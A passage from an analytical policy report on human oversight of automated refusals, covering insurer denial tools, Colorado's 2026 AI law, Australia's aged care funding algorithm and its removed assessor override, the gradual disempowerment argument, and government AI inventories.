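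These rules specify who must make a refusal, but a doctor can follow them without reviewing the case properly. Cigna's doctors, for example, reportedly signed PxDx denials in batches without opening patients' records. SB 1120 would forbid this for judgements of medical necessity, because it specifies what the clinician must consider. A regulator would still need time records or a sample of files to check whether the clinician had considered it.

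### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A prediction can also determine a refusal that a clinician signs. UnitedHealth is one of the two largest providers of Medicare Advantage, or private Medicare plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, such as days in a nursing facility. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company says that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the tool is a guide for families and care providers (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

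The health news site STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the program, whoever signed the denial. If it applied to the average stay, staff could let one patient stay longer when another left early.

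The cost of review is a weak reason to rush it here. A stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, and an hour of a doctor's time would be a small fraction of that.

The judge found that federal law displaced several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its policies (Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025)). UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of its physicians for the eight named patients. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over all or some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had requested (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand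 over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the two sides were still arguing over which defences the company could raise (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026)).

### Refusals and penalties that software issues alone

Many institutions automate refusals too. The Dutch agency for traffic fines penalises speeding drivers without an official looking at the case. Kela's software refuses social assistance when bank statements are missing. American card issuers refuse many applications automatically. The law requires them to give the main reasons, but scoring software can supply those. In Australia, software kept cancelling job-seekers' payments after Parliament had required an official to consider each case.

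Low stakes may explain why speeding fines are automated, but they don't explain automated benefit decisions, since losing a benefit can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Simple facts explain the fines and Kela's refusals better, because a camera records a speed and a bank statement is either in the file or not. They don't explain the Australian cancellations, because people miss appointments for reasons that no database records. Those job-seekers had little power to object, as did many of the people who were sent false debts under Robodebt. But foreigners who want to visit Canada also have little power, and officers still make the decisions to refuse them.

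The institution's own finances may account for more of the difference. An agency saves money by cancelling a benefit but not by refusing a visa. Canada has officers make visa refusals although its law lets software decide, whereas legislators had to require a human decision-maker for American medical denials and Australian benefit cancellations. Automatic refusals can be defensible when the facts are simple, but an agency that saves money from them may keep issuing them when the facts no longer are, especially if the people affected can't easily challenge them. A few well-known cases can only suggest this explanation. Testing it would require a survey of many agencies, including systems that have drawn no complaints.

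### From review before the decision to review on request

An institution can automate refusals and still let applicants ask for a human review afterwards. Suppose a card issuer refuses 100,000 applications a year, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing every refusal before it is issued would take about 33,300 hours a year, or about 23 reviewers working 120 hours a month. If only the 3% of applicants who ask for a review get one, the work takes 1,000 hours a year, which one reviewer can do.

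The later review may also be better, because a reviewer adds most when they have information the software lacked, and an applicant who objects can supply it. For example, the applicant might explain that an old debt belongs to someone with the same name. But the applicant has to notice the mistake and ask for a review, usually while living with the refusal.

From January 2027, California's new privacy rules generally let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides a human appeal, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026). People then have a chance of a human decision only after the automated one has been made. Britain's rules now work in much the same way for most decisions.

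### Colorado's 2026 law

Colorado has gone from regulating AI systems to regulating individual decisions. Its first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced that law before it took effect and dropped both duties (Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026)). From 1 January 2027, a company whose software materially influences an important decision must tell the person affected about an adverse outcome within 30 days and explain how to correct wrong data. If the person asks, the company must also offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

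Having someone check each output first does not by itself exempt a company from these duties (BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026)). Under the October draft of the rules, a tool would be presumed to have influenced a decision if a manager saw its score and the decision matched it (National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026)). This removes much of the incentive that Article 22 gives companies to keep a nominal reviewer.

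The law covers decisions about jobs, credit, housing, insurance and public benefits, but the state's Department of Law says that it doesn't apply to state and local governments, so it doesn't help a family whose benefit a state agency has stopped. It also generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law, which include health insurers (Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)).

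Much depends on what "commercially reasonable" means. Under rules the department proposed in August, an employer would have had to prove that a review was unreasonable (Duane Morris, 2026). It could cite its size, the cost and a shortage of qualified reviewers, but the harm to the person and whether it could be undone would also count. For a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the rules would presume that review was reasonable unless it was impossible or could not change the outcome. The reviewer would have to be independent where feasible and could not use automated decision software. The company would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. It would also have to record the times of the review, which would expose one that lasted seconds.

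Businesses objected to the cost. SIFMA, a financial industry association, asked that companies be allowed to refuse review of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job and credit card applications, if they disclosed the criteria (*Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules*, 2026). Volume alone is a weak argument unless a large share of applicants ask for review. The card issuer above could handle its requests with one reviewer, and would need about 12 if half of applicants asked. Disclosing the criteria also doesn't help someone whose data are wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least a year to comply. It argued that the Attorney General's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind future enforcement (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

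The department revised its proposal in October and adopted final rules in late November. The final rules, which may differ from the August version, specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. At the end of November, the Attorney General still had to issue a formal opinion on the rules before they could take effect (Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026)). The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court and has 28 days from the rules' adoption to request an injunction. A court order bars the Attorney General from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request (Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026)). Coloradans may therefore have a right to human review in January that the state can't yet enforce.

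### What appeals correct

Review on request protects only the people who request it. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 treatments, 2,000 of them wrongly. Patients appeal 15% of the wrong refusals and win 80% of those appeals. Another 100 patients appeal correct refusals, and all lose.

| | Refusals | Appealed | Reversed | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 2,000 | 300 | 240 | 1,760 |
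| Right refusals | 8,000 | 100 | 0 | 8,000 |
| All refusals | 10,000 | 400 | 240 | 9,760 |

The appeals corrected 240 mistaken refusals and left 1,760 in place. Of the patients whose mistaken refusals stood, 60 had appealed and lost, and 1,700 had never appealed. The insurer reversed 60% of the refusals that patients appealed, but only 20% of all its refusals were wrong. Applying the reversal rate to every refusal would give an estimate of 6,000 mistakes, three times the true number of 2,000.

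In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval, or 7.7% of the total. KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. This amounts to roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, and leaves about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

The reversals make up about 9% of all denials. If every remaining patient had appealed, the reversal rate for all denials could have been anywhere from about 9%, if they all lost, to about 98%, if they all won. The appeals data alone can't narrow that range. Doctors may appeal mainly when they expect to win, which would make the unappealed denials weaker cases on average. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

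An insurer may reverse a denial because the doctor sent a document with the appeal that was missing from the original request, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The reversal rate also depends on what happens to an appeal the insurer rejects. In Medicare Advantage, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to review appeals more carefully. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials there in 2025, compared with 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, which has no such automatic review (KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026)).

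The fall from 80.7% to 67% between the two years is not good evidence of a trend, because the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The new federal reporting rules require only percentages, so an insurer can report that it reversed 90% of appealed denials without disclosing how many appeals it received.

Even a successful appeal can come too late for a patient who has missed weeks of treatment, and it usually changes only that patient's case. If 50 of the 240 reversals in the example came from software misreading the same diagnosis code, the insurer could reopen the other refusals with that code without waiting for appeals. To find mistakes with no such pattern, it would have to review a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

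## Australia's aged care assessments: removing the power to overrule

In Australia, a trained assessor interviews each older person who applies for government-funded help at home, sometimes for as long as three hours. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level after the interview, and the assessor can't change it even if they think it is wrong. Of the four conditions for meaningful involvement, the assessor has information and time, and should have competence, but lacks authority over the result. The government still pays for the interviews, so cost and delay, the usual reasons for removing people from decisions, don't easily explain why assessors lost this authority.

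### From the interview to the funding level

The Support at Home programme subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening. The assessor visits the applicant, or telephones in about 24% of cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. The tool includes 11 validated clinical tests, such as memory and mobility tests, which the assessor uses as needed. One algorithm then applies section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to place the applicant at one of eight funding levels, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. A second algorithm sets the applicant's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

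In papers it released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes three layers in the funding calculation. They cover what the person can do, how well their current support meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. The Rules set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations, or statistical formulas.

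A second official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision. The algorithm doesn't use the notes an assessor types. Suppose a man depends on his wife to lift him, and she is about to have an operation. If none of the set questions covers this, the assessor can only record it in the notes. The notes may influence which services his support plan recommends, but not his budget for them.

The two algorithms can also make mistakes separately. SBS reported that the tool placed John Wilson, who was almost 92, at the second-highest funding level. This was worth A$58,000 a year, more than his family had expected. But the tool also gave him a low priority, which meant a ten-month wait, so a power to correct only the funding level would not have helped him.

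### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing the tool in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. An official told a Senate hearing that assessors could override the algorithm in that trial, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department, mainly to judge whether they were good enough for building a system that would operate "alongside funding assessments". It did not review the modelling, and whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker was "out of scope". Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding, and urged the department not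 to rely solely on Taylor Fry's opinion.

At that point, Taylor Fry understood that substantial testing would help decide how far a person kept final responsibility. The Medical Republic reports that the government removed the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But in the evidence it quotes, senior official Greg Pugh links that budget to the decision to use an algorithm and says only that the removal was "made by government", so the timing of the removal is slightly uncertain.

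The override function stayed in the software. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect, the department issued a revised manual. It still allowed assessors to override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term programme such as end-of-life care, but for ongoing home support they had to accept the level the tool assigned. The software would prompt assessors to give a reason for any override, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessors' employers.

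In its talking points, the department justified the restriction by citing "clear legal guidance" and section 81-10, which it said allowed no level other than the algorithm's. But the government had itself written the Rules containing that section, so a discretion test would not have protected the override.

### Consistency, speed and cost

The best-documented reason for the change is consistency. Pugh told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at the top level, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and cited A$4 billion in unspent funds.

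A gap that wide is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much assessors disagreed about similar people. Applicants in one place may have been frailer, perhaps because they waited longer to apply. The figures given to the Senate were not adjusted for health and living arrangements, as a fair comparison would require.

The unspent money is weaker evidence. Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* puts the balance at A$4.2 billion, or about A$14,000 a person. Some of those people may have had too much funding, but others may have been saving for an emergency or unable to find a provider. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that when an MP later complained that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in a year, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. The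 same shortage could explain part of the older balance.

Even if assessors were inconsistent, the government could have kept the override and supervised it. The software already recorded a reason for each override, so the department could have compared offices and questioned any that raised funding unusually often.

Rae has also defended automation for its speed. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he said the government had "brought wait times down" by applying the rules automatically. The wait for an assessment had reached ten months at its worst, and the median was now under a month. Speed may justify automating the calculation, but it is a poor reason to forbid overrides. If an override took ten minutes and assessors used it in one case in ten, it would add an average of one minute to an assessment that can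 last three hours. People also wait after their assessment, and on 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 were still waiting for the level of help the system had approved.

The government did not save the cost of the assessors either. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. Under the cost model, the government had already paid for the expensive part of the review, so an override would have cost almost nothing more.

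Funding for care was the larger sum at stake. If assessors raised the funding of 10,000 people by A$10,000 a year each, the government would have to spend another A$100 million a year. Families bear most of the loss when the algorithm gives too little, so a government worried about its budget would have a motive to stop assessors from overruling the algorithm.

The government may have removed the override to save money, but that motive is an inference. The evidence for it is that the department planned to use the trial data for budget costings, and Pugh complained of people receiving too much. Nothing that officials wrote or told the Senate confirms the motive, but the record is incomplete because the department blacked out parts of its October 2025 emails about the tool.

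Accountability does not appear among the stated reasons for removing the override. Officials used it to explain why a delegate still signs each decision.

### What the assessor still decides

At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate provided "a point of check and balance". She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person.

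A delegate who checks the answers might catch a mistake, such as an assessor recording that a woman could wash herself when the notes showed she needed help. Assessors also use clinical judgement when they fill in the tool, as the department says. But if the answers are correct and the formula gives them the wrong weight, neither official can change the result.

This arrangement also still allows the inconsistency that the government wanted to remove. Rae described the collection of clinical data as "subjective" and the application of the rules as "objective". If two assessors disagree about how much help a woman needs to wash, they will enter different answers, and the algorithm may give her different funding. An assessor who thinks the result is too low also has a reason to change the answers so that her needs look greater. That would be harder to supervise than an override, because it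 leaves a misleading record instead of a written reason. Nobody has published figures on how often assessors do this, and officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged a result.

Critics say the results are often wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, has collected over 150 examples, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. But 150 selected examples can't establish an error rate across hundreds of thousands of assessments, and providers gain when their clients have more to spend. The tool's handling of motor neurone disease is stronger evidence. People with this disease can decline quickly, and the tool repeatedly failed to classify their needs as urgent, as Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. In June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority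 pathway.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the system to Robodebt. The comparison is partly fair because staff in both cases could not correct a bad formula. But Robodebt used income figures that nobody had checked with the person, while an aged care assessor gathers the facts first. This makes the ban on overrides harder to justify, because the government has already paid someone to learn what the formula might miss.

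### Why 24 changes in 181 reviews is not an error rate

People who disagree with a decision have 28 days to ask the department to review it. Officials gave the Senate early figures on these reviews, and Liao gives later ones.

| | Senate hearing | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Requests finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decisions changed | 24 | 132 |
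| Changed, as a share of those finalised | 13% | 22% |

The early figures do not show that the algorithm is wrong 13% of the time or right 87% of the time, partly because the first requests to be finalised were not typical. Of the 425 requests that the department finalised between the two counts, 108 (25%) led to a change.

Many finalised requests also never produced a ruling on the decision. By June, applicants had withdrawn 215, and the department had found that 102 had no legal standing. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed 132, or 59% of the combined 224. These categories don't account for the other 65 finalised requests.

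More seriously, the existing review seems unable to correct the algorithm's own mistakes. If section 81-10 allows only the level that the algorithm produces, a reviewer can correct the assessment answers but not the formula. Rae drew a similar distinction in July 2026, when he described the existing review as the right route for problems with the clinical assessment and proposed another for people whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture".

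Suppose 100 people ask for a review. In 20 cases the formula worked properly but the assessor entered a wrong answer. In the other 80 the formula failed because it gave too little weight to the person's illness. Reviewers who must follow the formula will change the first 20 decisions and uphold the other 80, so they will correct none of the formula's own errors.

The number of review requests is more informative than the share that succeeded. The department received 170 in 2024–25, or about 14 a month. It received 989 in the first seven months of the new system, or about 141 a month, ten times as many. Some of the increase may reflect publicity or unfamiliar rules, but it suggests that many more people thought their result was wrong. Still, Rae said that only half a percent of the 260,000 people assessed between September and March had asked for a review, although that period includes two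 months before the change. As with other appeals, not asking for a review doesn't show that a person's result was right.

### The campaign to restore the override

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the tool. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation and called human oversight essential (Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*). HelloCare (2026) reported that Rae said he was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities and ordered a review of how it did so. But The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported that the review would not consider human oversight.

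The opposition Coalition, the Greens and Pocock then sponsored a bill to restore the override, which the Senate passed on 2 July (Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026)). The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could overturn a result when the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. If assessors could only raise results, the override could not correct the overfunding that Pugh described, and it would increase spending even if assessors were wrong as often as they were right.

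As the Senate prepared to vote, Rae offered a narrower alternative. A delegate who accepted the answers but thought the result didn't meet the person's needs could refer the case to the head of the department, who could make a different decision. This would restore some discretion, but not to the people who had met the applicant. It would also let the department control how many exceptions it made. If delegates referred half a percent of cases, the same share that now goes to review, the department would receive about 50 a week. Rae expected quick decisions, but he had not settled how the process would work.

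The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had defended the tool by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life reported that he also doubted the department understood the legal framework it had created. Yet a year earlier, the department had assured assessors that its legal guidance was clear.

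Anderson said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. In October 2025, an official had written in an email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions make sense, because anyone with the equations can follow them but the public did not have them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

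He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that he considered many of them inappropriate, but that is a judgement about the concerns people had raised. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, the investigation also raised a question about the assessors' competence, because the department had not checked that all of them held the required clinical qualifications.

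Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its escalation route. In November a Senate committee also called for a human override at the point of assessment, as one of 19 recommendations in an interim report. The committee was still asking for the change, so the Senate's bill had evidently not become law. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

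For now, the government is keeping the ban on overrides by assessors. It expects to open the review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which is due in the first half of 2027. That review could provide the tool's missing error rate if experienced clinicians reassessed a random sample of cases blind. It would also need to measure how often the clinicians disagree with one another, because the government's main argument for the algorithm is that human assessors disagree.

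## Whether people are being removed over time

Australia took the final decision away from its aged care assessors in one step, by changing the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people lose influence over institutions without anyone deciding that they should. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI takes over that work, it can weaken both formal controls such as voting and the influence people have because institutions need them.

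Applied to institutional decisions, the argument has four premises:

1. Automated decisions become cheaper and better than human ones.
2. Institutions that use them gain an advantage over those that don't.
3. Staff then lose the expertise to decide, so the change is hard to reverse.
4. Nobody who could stop the process has enough reason to.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) takes the third premise furthest. It argues that delegation weakens people's abilities until they can no longer contest what the system does, and their loss of power becomes permanent.

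### Cheaper software and better software

Lower software prices threaten the job of the caseworker who would otherwise make the decision. They don't change the value of a reviewer, which depends on how often the software is wrong, so higher accuracy is what threatens the reviewer's job. The hypothetical reviewer from the discussion of cost corrects half of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. Each review costs $30 and each wrong decision costs $5,000.

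| Share of outputs wrong | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|
| 4% | $52.00 |
| 3% | $26.50 |
| 2% | $1.00 |
| 1% | −$24.50 |

Cutting the software's error rate from 4% to 2% removes almost all of the reviewer's value, even though the reviewer is no worse at the job. The first premise is therefore plausible wherever software is improving and the institution measures its errors. Software that can read an applicant's letter also reduces the advantage reviewers get from extra information.

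People can make a smaller share of the decisions without losing work, though. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid processes 4 to 5 million claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day for each investigator, far more than anyone could read. The agency now runs about 250 models a day to flag suspicious bills, and its staff spend hours on the riskiest cases. The software examines claims that no investigator would have seen, and investigators still handle the cases where they can find out more.

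### Agencies without competitors

The second premise fits firms better than public agencies. A lender that pays for more reviewers than its rivals may have to charge more and lose customers, but a benefit office doesn't compete for claimants.

Tight budgets can put similar pressure on an agency. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts, because "we just don't have the resources anymore". At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people in the loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Both officials work in IT and were talking about AI tools in general, so their remarks are weak evidence about benefit or visa decisions.

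British councils are also short of money. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about public-sector AI, with services for children with special educational needs as the main example. Participants said that councils had few suppliers to choose from and little influence over them. One complained that suppliers wanted to add their own AI to their products and then charge councils for it. A council could therefore end up automating part of a decision because its existing software had changed, without considering what its staff should do.

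But a budget limit doesn't work in quite the same way as competition, which may put a firm that refuses to automate out of business. An agency that refuses may run up a backlog or ask for more money, and a legislature can choose to pay. Agencies that keep their caseworkers can therefore survive for decades beside others that don't. Austerity can also slow automation by cutting the staff who work on it. FedTech cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that the US tax authority lost 63 employees who had been working on AI to staff reductions.

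Governments also have motives that don't depend on rivals. Kulveit and colleagues cite motives such as efficiency, savings and control. Control fits the aged care case better than competition does, because the government kept paying for the assessors and removed only their power to overrule the algorithm.

### What happens to expertise

Staff can lose expertise in two ways: individuals get out of practice, or experienced people leave and nobody replaces them.

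Some medical evidence supports the first. Doctors at four clinics in Poland began using an AI aid that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. They found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the aid arrived, but in only 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign the aid at random, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. The finding also may not apply to judging whether a payment was a loan or wages, which is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen.

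There is less direct evidence from public agencies. The nearest example is the old Dutch systems whose rules even IT experts could no longer disentangle. This loss of knowledge about the systems would make it difficult to return to manual decisions even if caseworkers remembered their jobs perfectly. The US tax authority's loss of 63 employees is not an example, because they left through job cuts and their expertise was in building AI.

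Departures are easier to predict. If an office with 100 caseworkers stops hiring and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, it will have 59 after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty. Reversing the change is fairly easy in the first few years but later requires a major recruitment and training programme. The Chinese small-business lender described earlier brought loan officers back after only about two and a half years, and they added to its profits, but this is weak evidence of what would happen after twenty years.

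Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the loss could begin before the software takes over, through "anticipatory disinvestment". Young people may avoid training for work that they expect AI to do, and employers may stop paying for that training. An agency that had never automated anything could then find nobody to hire. Researchers could test this with training and recruitment figures for particular occupations, but they would have to separate the effects of fear of AI from those of ordinary changes in pay and demand.

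Staff who lose the power to override automated decisions sometimes keep the expertise to use it. Australia's aged care assessors still interview applicants and use their clinical skills every day, so restoring their override would take a change in the law but very little training.

### Two firms that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

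The 700 measured an amount of work, and Klarna had used outside contractors for much of its customer service, so the new recruitment does not mean that 700 people returned. It began as a small pilot, and Klarna did not announce a total to compare with the 700. Late in 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The assistant's workload therefore seems to have grown even as people came back.

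In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to the national workplace tribunal. It said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the roles. The workers could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave, so at most 45 people kept their old jobs.

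Klarna seems to have changed course because of quality, while a labour dispute revealed that the bank had misjudged its workload. Both firms reversed course while experienced staff were still easy to find, and the bank's staff had barely had time to leave. Neither case involved decisions like refusing a loan. Firms that reverse staff cuts also attract more attention than firms that don't, so two famous examples can't show how common reversals are.

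### Who might stop it

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario for including only feedback that strengthens the trend. He argues that people who expect to lose jobs or influence may organise against AI, and that their opposition can slow or reverse the process. Small examples include the bank workers' union, the Uber drivers who went to court in Amsterdam, and the senators who voted to restore the aged care override. Recent laws have moved in both directions, with Colorado adding a right to human review and Britain loosening its restrictions.

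These examples are evidence against the fourth premise if it means nobody will have a reason to resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance will succeed. The aged care assessors still have no override, and the Uber drivers sued only after losing their accounts. Benefit claimants seldom have anything like a union to act for them before the harm occurs.

The bank case also doesn't test the most worrying part of the argument. The bank reversed its decision because it still needed the workers to answer calls. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about what happens once institutions no longer need people, when a strike or a resignation would do the employer little harm. Voters and courts could still demand human decisions, but employees would have lost much of their power to insist on them. Evidence from 2026 can't settle how strong the remaining pressure would be.

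### What the American inventory counts

Public registers of government algorithms should show where people remain involved in decisions. The largest is the US federal inventory, where agencies list their own uses of AI each year. The total for 2024 was 2,133 uses, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. For 2025, 41 agencies reported just over 3,600, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

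The growth partly reflects better reporting. The number of uses NASA reported rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. NASA told FedScoop that the change came from new reporting requirements and feedback on its earlier list (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Agencies had retired about 9% of the uses listed, and among entries with a known stage, nearly 60% were still in development or on trial.

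Brookings also gives figures for several agencies by type of work.

| Agency | Type of work | Uses | Share of the agency's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | Benefits and service delivery | 17 | 52% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Health and medical services | 166 | 45% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Health and medical services | 89 | 20% |
| Department of Justice | Law enforcement | 170 | 54% |
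| Department of Homeland Security | Law enforcement | 86 | 36% |

These are counts of uses, not decisions, so one entry might cover a system that affects a million claims, while another might cover a tool that three researchers are trying out.

No reporting field directly records whether a person makes the decision. The closest are the questions about staff training, fail-safes and appeals in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office. Agencies have to answer those only for fully deployed "high-impact" uses. They classified 445 uses, or 12% of the total, as high-impact, and Government Executive (2026) reports that 215 of these were at Veterans Affairs. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information, according to Brookings.

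Like Article 22, the definition of high-impact gives agencies a reason to have a human reviewer, even a nominal one, and to emphasise that person's role. In 2024 the stricter rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but in 2025 they covered AI that served as "the principal basis" for one. An agency can now argue that its software only informs an official, and then it doesn't have to report what the official does.

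Some agencies seem to have used this argument. Of the entries that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 kept their high-risk status and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) looked at 32 reclassified entries from the Department of Justice and found that the department had justified every change with the same sentence. One entry was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records about people. The department described the tool's outputs identically in both years, but the question about an impact assessment, which it had left blank in 2024, no longer applied in 2025. A reader who counted only high-risk systems would mistake these changes of label for a reduction in the government's reliance on software.

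A memo from the federal personnel office may have a similar effect on hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office thinks AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't high-impact. If agencies follow this advice, they won't have to report the safeguards for a tool that ranks applicants before a manager sees them.

Other entries are too vague to use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found one that described an FBI tool's output only as "text". The inventory also omits the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as much of the oldest benefit automation. A US equivalent of the Dutch child benefit system could therefore decide three-quarters of claims without appearing in the inventory.

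### British and Dutch records

The British government's algorithmic transparency records are more useful on this point, because the template has fields for what decisions people make with the tool and how they review its output. Central departments have to publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, but councils, which provide many public services, don't. The answers are written in prose, so counting each type of human role would mean reading and classifying every record.

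Records like these also miss what staff do unofficially. Participants told Lyu and colleagues that council employees were secretly using ChatGPT, sometimes with sensitive case notes, and one said it had well over a thousand users a month at the council. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a child qualifies for support and copies the answer, the official record will still show a human decision.

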